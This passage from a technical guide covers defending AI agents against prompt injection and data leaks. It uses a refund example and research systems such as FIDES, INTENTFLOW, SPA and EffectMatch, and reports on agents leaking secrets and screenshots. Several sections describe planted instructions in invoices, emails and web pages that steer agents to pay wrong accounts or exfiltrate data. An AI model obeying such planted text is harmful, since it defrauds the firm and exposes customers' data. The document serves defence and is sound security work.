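The model can ask to see a variable's contents, but the whole context then takes on the variable's restrictions. It can also have a separate model read the variable and answer a question with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy can accept a single yes or no because it is unlikely to carry an attacker's instructions. This is less reassuring for refunds, where a false "yes" to "Did the customer return the goods?" might be enough to lose EUR 1,840.00.

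The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and a set of planted instructions. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent without label checks. With the checks, no attack succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, but both completed fewer ordinary tasks than the unchecked agent in most settings.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
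|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking failures were intended, because the tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a planted instruction works. Other failures came from the model confusing variable names. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's result on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

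These results concern prompt injection and show little about keeping values from the model's provider. FIDES assumes that the model is trusted and that attackers can't see requests to it. In the tests, it hid values from the model only when they were untrusted, never because they were confidential. To keep tn_4471 from the provider, the runtime would have to treat every request to the model as a disclosure and check that the model is a permitted reader. Even with labels, someone who sees which tools the agent calls could infer something about the data.

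Kolluri and colleagues built a successor, PRUDENTIA, in which the model can see the labels and policies and plan around them. They counted the approvals needed on AgentDojo's completed tasks, assuming a person would approve each one. With the model o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals on average and FIDES needed 36.8. Their completion rates were similar, at 73.2% and 75.7%. The researchers caution that labels can replace approvals as a defence against attacks, but not as a check on whether the model has misunderstood a task. They suggest showing reviewers the labels and the origin of the data, but did not test whether this improves decisions.

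### When the model rewrites the data

When a model reads two texts and writes a third, the runtime can't determine which of them the new text draws on. FIDES therefore gives everything the model writes the combined label of everything in its context. The label still applies when the model paraphrases a text, but it is often too strict. If the model reads the complaint and then writes "Good morning", FIDES treats the greeting as untrusted.

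A more permissive method, which Costa and colleagues describe but don't use, estimates which messages influenced an answer. It then generates the answer again from those messages alone and gives the new answer only their labels. If the firm used this method, it would be relying on the estimate.

Other systems search for the value itself, so they catch copies but not paraphrases. SlotGuard's graph, for example, would probably miss a description that identifies a client without using any part of its name. Sim, an open-source system for running agent workflows, searches for exact matches to secrets, and its developers say it misses a secret in another encoding.

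In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a web page contains a patient's confidential note and a hidden instruction to paraphrase it in a research memo. The agent's memo describes the patient's cancer and treatment without repeating a sentence of the note. The paper's program, NeuroTaint, examines the record of a run afterwards and compares meanings as well as wording. If it finds no similarity, it tests whether the agent would have taken the same action without the suspect text.

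The NeuroTaint evaluation used 400 scenarios, half of which involved a real flow of information from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, used as a detector in the same evaluation, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms.

This comparison probably makes FIDES look worse than it is. The researchers wrote the benchmark, and FIDES was designed to block actions, not to find flows afterwards. Its false alarms are to be expected, since it treats everything the model writes as derived from everything the model has read. Forty of its misses came from four agent frameworks in which it flagged nothing, possibly because of how the researchers connected it. NeuroTaint runs too late to stop a payment, and most of the flows it missed involved repeated paraphrasing or stored text.

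A value can lose its label in storage even if nobody changes the words. In another scenario, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast and copies it into a report three days later. The new session has no record of where the forecast came from. Sim stores an encrypted record of the source with the saved content. If the record is missing when a run is about to send data out, Sim withholds the data. It still lets a team read its own old files, but logs that it couldn't establish their history. The billing firm could treat an unlabelled value the same way, showing it to the reviewer with a warning but keeping it from the model and the processor.

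### A trusted source can supply the wrong value

Which sources are acceptable depends on the field. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains a planted instruction to pay account C. The agent can take the amount from the invoice, but only the user can decide who gets the money. For a refund, the tenant should come only from the runtime and the recipient only from the invoice records, while the agent's reason can draw on the customer's email.

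Rules like these would not catch the mistake with the delivery charge, because the invoice total came from the firm's own records. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) calls such a value trusted but unauthorized. In its example, a user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The address is genuine and the directory is trustworthy, but the user didn't ask to send the summary to the legal team.

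INTENTFLOW turns the user's request into a list of what the user authorized, such as a recipient, a file or a database. It uses a directory of aliases to find the address for "my manager". Before a tool runs, INTENTFLOW compares the tool's arguments with the list and checks where each argument came from.

The main test, published in November 2026, had 200 synthetic attacks. A second test had 50 ordinary tasks and 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from a trusted source.

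| What the system checks | Attacks that succeeded in the main test | Wrong values from trusted sources that got through | Ordinary tasks rejected in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 101 of 200 (50.5%) | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Exact match with the request | 74 of 200 (37.0%) | 0 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Source and the user's intent | 48 of 200 (24.0%) | 11 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Full INTENTFLOW, with further checks | 24 of 200 (12.0%) | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

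Checking only the source let through every wrong value from a trusted source. Considering the user's intent accounts for much of the improvement in the main test, but the fall from 24.0% to 12.0% came from separate checks on database queries.

The exact comparison stopped all the attacks in the second test, but it also rejected 16 ordinary tasks because the user had referred to a person or service by an alias. The check, which the researchers call "CaMeL-style", is their own simplified version of CaMeL, so these rejections don't show how CaMeL itself would perform.

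All 24 attacks that got past the full system changed content, such as an email's subject or a file's text, but did not change the recipient. An attacker could therefore still put a misleading message in an email to the right customer.

In its tests, INTENTFLOW received correct lists of what the user wanted and labels showing which documents contained planted text. A real system would have to work out both and would make mistakes. In a further test with service addresses, the full system completed only 14 of 30 ordinary tasks. Asking a person about the unresolved addresses raised this to 28, assuming the person always answered correctly.

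For the billing firm, the runtime should keep the staff member's instruction separate from the complaint and compare the call with the instruction. If the instruction mentions the delivery charge, code can find that line on the invoice and reject EUR 1,840.00. If staff wrote only "Deal with this complaint", there is no amount to compare, so the card should show "Chosen by the model. The request gives no amount." The Verifiable Action Card gives a similar warning.

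### When nearly everything becomes restricted

The combining rule can only remove readers and lower trust, so in a long task the agent may end up with data it can hardly use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. Suppose the billing agent handles complaints about ten clients in one context. By the tenth, everything it writes is untrusted, and only staff with access to all ten clients may read it.

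Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, used simulations to test how far different arrangements of agents can prevent this. They measured the share of tool calls that ran under a high-sensitivity label or introduced one. Passing messages through a central coordinator raised this share, because the coordinator picked up every label. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, the share was about five percentage points higher than with direct links between the agents. It fell when the researchers used more agents or gave the sensitive tools to only a few of them, but no arrangement avoided the problem.

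The simulation used no language model and assumed that agents remember everything they read, so the exact figures may not apply to real systems. But the billing firm can still use the general result by starting a new context for each complaint, labelling individual fields instead of whole tool results, and keeping client records away from the agent that reads emails.

The firm also needs controlled exceptions. Declassification permits a particular release of sensitive information, and endorsement lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the list once instead of approving ten actions. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user overlooks it, the agent can carry that out too. A refund reviewer should endorse something much narrower,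 such as the customer's claim that they returned the goods.

Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of PRUDENTIA because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, and they ask for approval of each call instead. This would suit the billing firm, since permission to name Harrow Kitchen Supply in one email shouldn't make the name available to the model in every later task.

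### Labels the model writes about itself

If a developer asks the model to label the source of each argument it writes, the runtime has to check those labels. The model might write `"source": "stated by staff"` beside an amount, but it may not be able to identify what influenced its output, and an attacker can plant an instruction to write that label.

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for checking such claims. With each tool call, the model fills in a form about the user's intent, the expected effect, the risk and any untrusted text it relied on. The server compares the form with facts it holds independently. It refuses the call if the form contradicts a firm fact or omits a relevant untrusted source, and sends uncertain cases to a person. If everything matches, the call still has to pass the ordinary permission checks.

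The model's claims can only make the decision stricter. If the model reports high uncertainty, a person reviews the call, but a report of low uncertainty has no effect. *SafeFlow* (2026) similarly lets a model's explanation point to evidence but not authorize a release. If label sources disagree, the system keeps all their labels.

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, and the system gave the specified result in all of them. It allowed none of the 96 calls with a serious contradiction. These results show that the program follows its own rules, but not how well it would handle unfamiliar attacks. In a small test based on AgentDojo, existing controls already prevented all 12 attacks from running automatically, and the new check turned them into outright refusals.

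The refund card should therefore take its labels from the runtime. If the model labels the amount as stated by staff, the runtime can check the staff member's instruction for an amount and refuse the call if it finds none. Any text the model generates about its sources should go in the agent's reason, which the card already marks as written by the agent.

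## Approving an action when some values are not yet known

The dollar charge on the refund card has no source label because the processor won't calculate it until it makes the refund. The reviewer has to approve the EUR 1,840.00 refund without knowing exactly how much will leave Harrow Kitchen Supply's dollar account. The charge is a deferred value, meaning it doesn't exist yet when the reviewer decides. An approval can still cover it if the card shows where the value will come from and how large it may be.

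### Three blanks that look alike

A field on the card may be blank because the runtime is hiding the value from this reviewer, because the value doesn't exist yet, or because a fault has lost it. If the card showed a dash in all three cases, every refund would have a dash for the key and another for the dollar amount. If a fault then dropped the tenant, the client field would show a dash too, and a reviewer who had seen hundreds of harmless dashes might well approve the refund.

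| Why the field is blank | Example | What the card should show | Can the reviewer approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from this reviewer | The key behind refunds-prod | "Set. Hidden from reviewers." | Yes, after checking the label and permissions |
| Not yet determined | Dollar amount charged | "Set by the processor at payment. Limit: USD 2,050." | Yes, if the limit is acceptable |
| Missing by mistake | Client | "Missing. Refund blocked." | No |

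The runtime has to choose the mark based on the information it has about the field. Before it marks a value as hidden, it should check that the value exists, or the mark could conceal a missing key. Before it marks a value as not yet determined, it should identify the step that will produce the value. If any other required field is empty, the runtime should treat it as an error and block the refund. An empty optional field, such as a note to the customer, can show "None".

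A value can also be both secret and undetermined. For example, if M. Keller had to collect the refund in cash, the processor might generate a pickup code that only the customer should see. The runtime should therefore record separately whether a value exists and who may see it.

### How Terraform shows unknown values

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, sets up servers, databases and other infrastructure. It prints a plan of its changes for a person to approve before applying them. In the plan for a new database, the password might appear as `(sensitive value)` and the database's ID as `(known after apply)`. HashiCorp's *References to Named Values* explains that Terraform can't predict such an ID because the remote system assigns it when creating the object.

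Terraform also distinguishes an unknown value from a null, which means there is no value. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform data concepts*, an optional setting can be null but a required one cannot. HashiCorp's *Resource Plan Checks* shows that Terraform's testing tools for plugin developers have separate checks for sensitive and unknown values.

Terraform treats any value it calculates even partly from an unknown one as unknown too. For example, a setting that uses a new server's ID stays unknown until the server exists. The refund's confirmation email has a similar dependency because it will quote the refund number. A card for that email should show the full text with a marked gap for the number.

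Terraform allows some values in a plan to be unknown, but the number of copies of each resource must be known before anyone approves the plan. The same rule would suit refunds. A reviewer can reasonably approve one refund at an unknown exchange rate, but shouldn't approve "refund every invoice that the search finds" without knowing how many invoices it will refund.

After the approval, Terraform makes a final plan for each resource once the earlier steps have supplied the missing values. The Terraform specification for plugin developers separates this plan from the initial one. According to a guide by Mintlify, values known in the initial plan must stay identical in the final one, while unknown values can become known or more specific. A plugin can narrow an unknown value in advance, for instance by guaranteeing that an address will start with `https://`. If the result doesn't match the plan,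 the plugin must return an error.

Approving an action fixes its known values but leaves the unknown ones fairly open. Cloud Posse points out that Terraform always requires approval but doesn't always show the exact details of a change.

Unknown values can also crowd a plan. In one example from the forum discussion *Best practices for handling "known after apply" plan verbosity in TPF resources*, Terraform planned to change a single resource, but the plan marked its disk size, volume type, zone name and other details as `(known after apply)`. Some of the listed changes may never happen. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* explains that this occurs when Terraform has to reread some data during the apply stage, so it marks everything that depends on the data as a possible change. This is cautious, but people who see many false warnings probably read them less carefully.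 The refund card should prominently mark only the unknown values that could change the reviewer's decision, which include the dollar amount but not the refund number.

### Masked values in saved plans

The mark `(sensitive value)` changes only what Terraform displays. HashiCorp's *Manage sensitive data in your configuration* states that Terraform still writes the value to its saved plans and to the state file, its record of the infrastructure. On a developer's own computer, the state file is plain text, so anyone who can open it can read the password. `terraform output` also prints sensitive values in plain text when run with `-json` or `-raw`.

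An approval system makes the same mistake if it shows the payment key as a row of dots but saves the whole pending refund.

HashiCorp has since added ways to avoid storing the value. Terraform 1.10 introduced ephemeral values, which are available while Terraform runs but never go into a plan or state file. Terraform limits where developers can use them because an ordinary setting would save them. Version 1.11 added write-only arguments, which let Terraform pass a value, such as a database password, to the resource it is creating without keeping the value afterward.

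The person who approves the plan loses some information as a result. HashiCorp's *Use write-only arguments* explains that Terraform doesn't store the old password, so it can't detect a change or show a comparison. Instead, a developer who wants to replace the password raises a version number, `password_wo_version`, from 1 to 2, and the plan shows that change. The reviewer learns that somebody wants to replace the password but can't check that the new one is different. If a developer changed the password but forgot to raise the number, the plan would show no change.

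The runtime can leave the payment key out of the saved refund because the reviewer needs only the key's label and permissions. It still has to save the tenant, which it should encrypt.

### A limit for the dollar charge

`(known after apply)` shows that a value will come but usually not how large it may be, which isn't enough for a payment. A deferred value on the refund card needs a type, the step that will produce it, a permitted range, and a rule for values outside the range:

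```json
{
  "field": "dollar_amount_charged",
  "type": "amount in USD",
  "produced_by": "processor's currency quote",
  "maximum": "2050.00",
  "if_outside": "return_to_reviewer"
}
```

The type catches an answer in the wrong currency. A minimum would also help, since a charge of USD 20.06 would suggest a misplaced decimal point. Similarly, Terraform lets developers attach conditions to a resource, for example that a machine image must suit a certain type of processor (HashiCorp, *The lifecycle Meta-Argument*).

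With a limit of USD 2,050, the exchange rate determines what happens after the approval:

| Dollars per euro | Charge for EUR 1,840.00 | What the runtime does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | USD 2,005.60 | Makes the refund |
| 1.12 | USD 2,060.80 | Returns it to the reviewer, USD 10.80 over the limit |

The refund goes back to the reviewer if the rate rises above about 1.114. The dollar limit should come from the firm's rules or the reviewer, not the model. A limit of USD 2,006 would send many refunds back over tiny movements in the rate. At USD 5,000, almost none would come back, but the approval would permit a charge more than twice what the reviewer expected.

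The limit protects the client only if the runtime can enforce it before the money moves. The processor may offer a quote that holds the rate for a few minutes, or it may accept a maximum along with the refund and refuse anything higher. If it does neither, the runtime will receive the USD 2,060.80 figure only after the client has paid. The card should then label the limit an estimate, because the firm can't enforce it.

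If the refund comes back for approval, the new card should show the quoted charge next to the old limit. The quote may expire while the reviewer decides, and the next one may be higher again. The reviewer can avoid repeated approval cards by raising the limit to, say, USD 2,100 instead of approving exactly USD 2,060.80. The limit is part of what the reviewer approved, so the hash that binds the approval should cover it.

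### Approving a tool, an exact call or a call with limits

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses small model agents to prove what different approvals prevent. In its Tool Approval example, an agent reads an email, receives a reply that its user, Alice, has approved, and sends the reply. Alice's approval permits the next use of the send tool, whatever the message contains. An attacker sends an email instructing the model to send private data from the agent's memory. If the model obeys after Alice approves her reply but before the agent sends it, the attacker gets the data. Sending the data also uses up the approval, so the system blocks Alice's reply.

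In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact message, so a planted instruction can send only the reply she approved. Dongol proves that every approved reply eventually goes out and nothing else does, provided the model doesn't keep following planted instructions forever. A small leak remains if the attacker can measure when messages arrive. When the private data happens to match the approved reply, the planted call succeeds and the reply arrives one step early, which reveals the match.

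A reviewer can't approve an exact refund while the dollar amount is unknown, so the approval has to allow a range. Dongol's closest example is an agent that may fetch only one approved web address. This rule stops the model from sending a secret to an attacker inside a web address. But a planted instruction could make the model fetch the approved page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. An attacker who can see whether the approved request went out learns whether the secret is 0.

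An attacker may be able to exploit any choice that an approval leaves to the model. If the refund approval let the model pick an amount up to USD 2,050, a planted instruction could turn a EUR 50 refund into a much larger one. An approval should therefore set a limit in place of an exact value only when a trusted step supplies that value. Here, the processor calculates the dollar amount from the euro amount fixed in the approval.

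| Scope of approval | What it permits | What may still be unknown | What a planted instruction could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Any one refund | Everything about the refund | Refund a different invoice |
| An exact call | EUR 1,840.00 on INV-208 for tn_4471, at a fixed dollar charge | Only results, such as the refund number | Start the same refund early |
| A call with limits | The same refund, at any charge up to USD 2,050 | The dollar charge as well | Start it early, perhaps at a worse rate |

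Dongol's proofs cover information leaks, not unwanted payments, and apply only to agents that follow a plan fixed before they read any untrusted text. They don't cover a billing agent that decides what to do after reading a complaint. In such an agent, a planted call could still use up a tool approval, because nothing in the approval would distinguish the planted call from the intended one.

### Plans that name future results

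In *SPA*, published in August 2026, the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Later steps refer to earlier results by name, although those results don't exist yet. A refund plan in this style could look like this:

1. Ask the processor for a quote to refund EUR 1,840.00 on INV-208. Call the result `quote`.
2. If `quote.dollars` is at most 2,050, continue. Otherwise, ask the reviewer and stop.
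3. Make the refund at the quoted rate. Call the result `refund`.
4. Email `refund.number` to `[EMAIL_1]`.

SPA's planning language can express the comparison with 2,050 but has no arithmetic, so a tool has to convert the euros and return the dollar amount. These restrictions let a checker trace where each value will go before the agent does anything. The checker uses the labels of the sources and the rules for each tool to decide whether a later step may use a result. If any tool step breaks a rule, SPA rejects the entire plan. It doesn't let the model revise a rejected plan, because repeated attempts might get an unsafe plan past the checker.

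The agent can't add or reorder steps after the check, so a reviewer who sees the plan knows which actions are possible. The reviewer may still not know how many actions will run, because SPA allows a plan to repeat steps for every item in a list that an earlier step will produce. Terraform's rule about counts would forbid this. A firm that asks people to approve such plans should cap the number of repetitions.

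The researchers tested SPA on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and ran 949 attacks against it.

| SPA with the installed tools | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Without label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| With label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |

The label checks stopped the last four successful attacks, but the agent completed little more than half as many tasks. With the checks on, SPA rejected about 53% of the plans, typically because a plan passed untrusted tool output to an action that required trusted data. The refund plan would fail for the same reason if the firm labelled the processor's quote as untrusted.

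The experiments used one model, gpt-5.4-nano, and didn't include an agent that plans as it goes, so they don't show how many of the failures came from having to plan in advance. They also don't show whether people can judge such plans, because code did all the checking.

### Approvals that lapse when circumstances change

To prevent stale consent, EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (September 2026), ties each approval to the current state of the task, the version of the plan, an expiry time and a single run. If a reviewer approves an invoice payment and the firm then puts the vendor on a blocklist, EffectMatch treats the approval as out of date, even though the payment call hasn't changed.

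The firm has to decide which changes cancel an approval. If any edit to the client's record did, correcting a phone number would send the refund back to the reviewer. The refund's approval should probably lapse if the invoice's status, the client's status, the recipient or the key's permissions change.

EffectMatch also marks an approval as used before the action starts, so a retry after a crash needs a new approval. This prevents a double payment when the processor has made the refund but its answer never arrived. The refund number is then still blank, and labelling it "not yet known" would be misleading because nobody can be sure that a refund exists. EffectMatch classifies the outcome as indeterminate and blocks later steps until somebody resolves it. The firm's records should likewise show "Outcome unknown. Do not retry."

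In one test, the researchers wrote down the correct results of twelve shopping, customer-support and travel tasks in advance. EffectMatch accepted all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result. In 45 runs, the result was correct but the approval belonged to a different run. EffectMatch rejected all 45 with its full checks, but accepted all 45 when the researchers removed the link between approval and run. When they removed the rule that each approval can be used only once, all 20 attempts to reuse an approval caused a duplicate effect. The researchers designed these faults, so the tests show what each check does, but not how often such faults happen in practice.

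EffectMatch compares an action's result with what somebody approved in advance, which is difficult if part of the result is unpredictable. In tests with live agents, the researchers therefore ignored the identifiers that a shop assigned to new cart items, but still compared the items' other details. The runtime could treat the refund number the same way, while still checking the invoice, recipient and amount.

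### One early approval or several late ones

A reviewer can approve the whole refund plan before it starts, or approve each call once its values are known. Suppose the firm requires approval for both the refund and the email. Approving each call then takes two cards, while approving the plan takes one, plus another whenever the charge exceeds the limit. If that happened with one refund in twenty, approving the plan would average 1.05 cards per refund. Approving longer plans this way could avoid more interruptions, but they also have more values that might fall outside their limits.

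Someone who reviews the plan in advance sees how the steps fit together and can refuse before anything has happened. This could help with the problem that Hossain and colleagues studied, where each action looked harmless but the sequence broke the user's restrictions. None of these studies tested whether people notice more when they see the plan in advance.

A reviewer who approves late in the process sees the real values, including the exact charge and the refund number in the email. But earlier steps have already run by then, so a reviewer who notices that the client is wrong while reading the email is too late to stop the refund.

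Some problems don't show on either kind of card. EffectMatch tested 38 pairs of actions that looked identical before execution, although one action in each pair had a hidden extra effect. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the approver. It allowed eight of the harmless actions, which meant also allowing the matching actions with hidden effects, so it could prevent only 30 of the 38 effects. A more careful approver couldn't have told the actions in a pair apart either. Checking the results after execution distinguished all 38 pairs. The firm therefore needs such a check as well as an approval, although for a payment the check may only reveal the damage.

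The billing firm can avoid much of the choice by finding out what it can before it asks for approval. Requesting a quote doesn't move money, so the runtime should get one before it builds the card. If the reviewer answers while the quote is valid, the charge is no longer a deferred value and the approval can cover an exact call. If the reviewer takes longer, the runtime can get a new quote and apply the limit of USD 2,050. The same approval can cover the confirmation email, since its only unknown is the refund number.

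Late approval is better when the firm can't set a sensible range for the unknown value. A charge that is USD 10 higher than expected may be acceptable, but a bank account number that differs by one digit may belong to someone else. If the recipient of a payment is still unknown, the reviewer should wait to approve the payment until the runtime can show the recipient.

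## Redacting and keeping the transcript

Once the processor has paid M. Keller, the firm needs a record of the refund. An engineer may ask tomorrow why the confirmation email failed, and an auditor may ask next year who approved the payment. Saving everything the runtime handled could answer both questions, but it would leave tn_4471, the customer's address and perhaps even the API key in a file that many people can open. Copies also end up in places other than the transcript.

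### Where one refund leaves copies

Some of these copies are in traces. A trace is a timed record of each step a program took, which developers use to find faults.

| Place | What the refund could leave there | Why it is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The customer's name and address, quoted from the complaint | The details are in ordinary sentences |
| Tool arguments | The tenant, and the key if the tool receives it as an argument | The model's own call doesn't contain them |
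| Tool results | The whole customer record that came back with INV-208 | The agent needed only a few fields |
| Error messages | The recipient's address, or a failed request with the key in its header | Separate software often collects errors |
| Traces | Copies of everything above | They often go to an outside company |
| Approval records | The card, with the client's name and the recipient | The approval page may keep its own copy |
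| Saved permissions | The exact command that somebody approved | They look like harmless settings |
| Screenshots | Everything that was on the page | Text filters can't read them |

Secrets can also end up in other files that coding agents use. Cybernews reports that researchers found secrets in agents' memory files and in notes they leave for later sessions. According to SC Media, the security company GitGuardian found more than 24,000 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol.

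Screenshots are probably the hardest to clean. To improve agents, developers need screenshots and other data on what people do on their computers, but Beaumont (2026) argues in *ScreenLeak* that they can share or log almost none of it because the frames are full of names, customer identifiers and keys. An agent's own screenshots of customer records would raise the same problem.

A firm may not know a copy exists. The security vendor Glow found the 13,000 screenshots that coding agents had published, and described them in *PixelLeak*. In 93% of cases the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026). A company that searched only its official accounts would have missed them. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) notes that Glow hasn't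 published how it found or counted the images, or said whether outsiders took any. The agents looked for another place to put images because GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach them to a code review until September 2026.

### Approvals that saved passwords

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs most commands. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in the project folder, in a file called `.claude/settings.local.json`. Some rules contain a pattern and others contain the exact command. A file with one of each could look like this:

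```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(curl -H 'Authorization: Bearer EXAMPLE-KEY' https://pay.example/refunds)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The second rule contains a key. The approval system has to record what the developer allowed, but it copied the whole command, including the key, which it didn't need to record.

In November 2026 Apiiro, an application security vendor, reported finding 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, of which 1,122 held at least one real secret. Those 1,122 copies contained 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords and 23 AWS keys. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* gives the fullest account. Apiiro's widely reported total of 2,539 is larger because it includes secrets from older versions of the file, from saved chat transcripts, and from a settings file that teams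 share deliberately. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) puts the number of these additional secrets at 1,160.

About 1% of the public copies held a secret. The rate for private copies may differ, since developers who publish their settings may be less careful than others, or may work on projects with less to protect. Apiiro didn't test whether the credentials worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

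GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, searched everything developers had pushed to GitHub since January 2025, including files they later deleted. It found 31,088 credentials, 5,343 of which worked when it detected them, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). Both companies benefit from alarming numbers, but they searched in different ways and found the same fault. The monthly count fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

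The companies and Anthropic disagree about how the files became public. Claude Code sets Git, the program that tracks and shares versions of code, to ignore the file, so Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, argued that people must have created and uploaded the exposed copies by hand. GitGuardian checked about 3,000 appearances of secrets and found every one in a rule with the exact form that the approval prompt writes. Apiiro found that Claude had co-authored a change to the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories. The instruction to ignore the file stays on one developer's computer, so it doesn't protect a colleague who copies the project. A published software package can also include the file, as Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes.

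Scanners would have caught only some of these secrets. Of the 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Neither flagged the remaining 215, often because a password typed into a command doesn't look like a key.

Apiiro advises developers to approve patterns instead of exact commands. This keeps the secret out of the saved rule, but a rule that allows any `curl` command permits requests to any address, so the approval is no longer tied to one action. Apiiro's other suggestion is safer. The command contains a reference such as `$PAYMENT_KEY`, and the computer fills in the key when the command runs, so the saved rule can stay exact without holding the key. Likewise, the billing firm's approval record should contain the label refunds-prod and never the key.

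### Redacting before writing, and masking on display

A system can remove a value before it writes the record, or write the value and hide it on screen. The second method, masking, is easy to mistake for the first. A masked value is still in the database, the backups and the search index, just as passwords remain in Terraform's state file.

Masking is reversible, so an administrator can turn the mask off if an auditor needs to identify the tenant. Redacting values before writing the transcript leaves nothing to steal, but the firm can't recover a value it removed by mistake. If a faulty filter mistook every invoice number for a phone number, a year's transcripts would be useless for an audit.

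Redaction has to happen before anything is written to storage. Some systems save the raw event to a queue or a debug file and redact it a few minutes later. A backup or crash report made in those minutes keeps the raw copy. The billing firm can avoid this by passing every message, result and error through one redaction function before storing it.

That function should use the information the runtime already has. The runtime injected tn_4471, so it can remove the value from the tenant field without recognising it. It can then search the remaining text for values in the session table and replace them with their placeholders. Pattern matching comes last, for secrets that the runtime has no record of.

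Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction* shows what patterns alone can catch. Grafana sells monitoring software, and its agent product can scan records inside the customer's application before sending them to Grafana. The patterns come from gitleaks, with a broader rule for text such as `PASSWORD=`. The scanner replaces each match with a label such as `[REDACTED:github-pat]`. It covers email addresses but not names, street addresses or phone numbers, and a developer has to switch it on. Even then, it doesn't redact users' messages unless the developer changes another setting, so a key that a customer pastes into a complaint would reach the log.

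Grafana's page also contradicts itself about whether the scanner checks the model's replies for secrets. One passage says it does, and another says it doesn't check generated text. A firm that relies on this check should test it by putting a made-up key in a reply and looking for the key in the log.

### What tracing tools record by default

Developers often add tracing with a line or two of code, so the default settings decide what most firms store.

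OpenTelemetry is an open standard for traces that many monitoring products accept. By default, a library that follows its conventions for generative AI records facts such as the model's name, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and the time taken. It should leave out messages, standing instructions, tool arguments and tool results unless the developer asks for them. The conventions also describe storing this content separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace.

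OpenAI's Agents SDK has the opposite default. It records traces that include the inputs and outputs of both the model and its tools, and sends them to OpenAI. A developer can keep the traces but leave out this content by setting `trace_include_sensitive_data` to false, or turn tracing off. A firm that uses the SDK with another company's model should check these settings too, because the SDK can still upload traces to OpenAI if it finds an OpenAI key.

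The SDK's default helps a developer who is building an agent with invented customers and wants to see why it chose the wrong tool. The same settings become a problem when the agent serves real customers. In the refund, the recorded arguments would omit the tenant because the model didn't write it, but a tool result that mentioned tn_4471 would put it in the trace.

### A redacted transcript and a sealed record

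The firm doesn't have to choose one level of detail for every reader. It can write a redacted transcript for routine use and keep the full values in a sealed record, an encrypted copy that only authorised people can open. The entry for the refund could look like this:

```json
{
  "event": "refund_invoice",
  "invoice": "INV-208",
  "amount": "EUR 1,840.00",
  "tenant": "code:7c1e...",
  "paid_to": "[PERSON_1]",
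  "credential": "refunds-prod",
  "approved_by": "staff_22",
  "approval_hash": "b40d...",
  "sealed_record": "sr_5521"
}
```

An engineer can see from this what the agent did and in what order. The sealed record sr_5521 contains the tenant, the recipient, the processor's full response and the card as the reviewer saw it. It doesn't contain the API key, because investigators never need a key's characters.

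The approval hash links the transcript to the sealed record, which also holds the completed call and the random approval number that went into the hash. An investigator can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the transcript. If they match, the sealed record holds the unedited call that the reviewer approved.

The runtime can seal a record in these steps:

1. It creates a new encryption key for this record and encrypts the full values with it.
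2. It asks a separate key service to encrypt that key with a master key, which never leaves the service.
3. It stores the encrypted values together with the encrypted key, and erases the readable key from memory.
4. It writes the redacted entry, and only then sends the refund. It adds the processor's answer afterwards in the same way.

The runtime should have permission to seal records but not to open them. Someone who breaks into it could then read the refunds in progress but not last year's. To open a record, an investigator gives a reason and a case number, and a second person has to approve large batches. The key service decrypts the record's key and logs the request where the investigator can't edit it.

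Each record also needs an expiry date. If customers can dispute a card payment for several months, the firm has to keep the sealed record at least that long. Deleting old records from every backup is hard, but the firm can keep the records' encrypted keys in a separate store with short-lived backups and delete the keys there. The encrypted values may survive on an old backup tape, but nobody can read them without the keys. This works only if nobody has saved a readable copy, for example by pasting a sealed record's contents into an email about the case.

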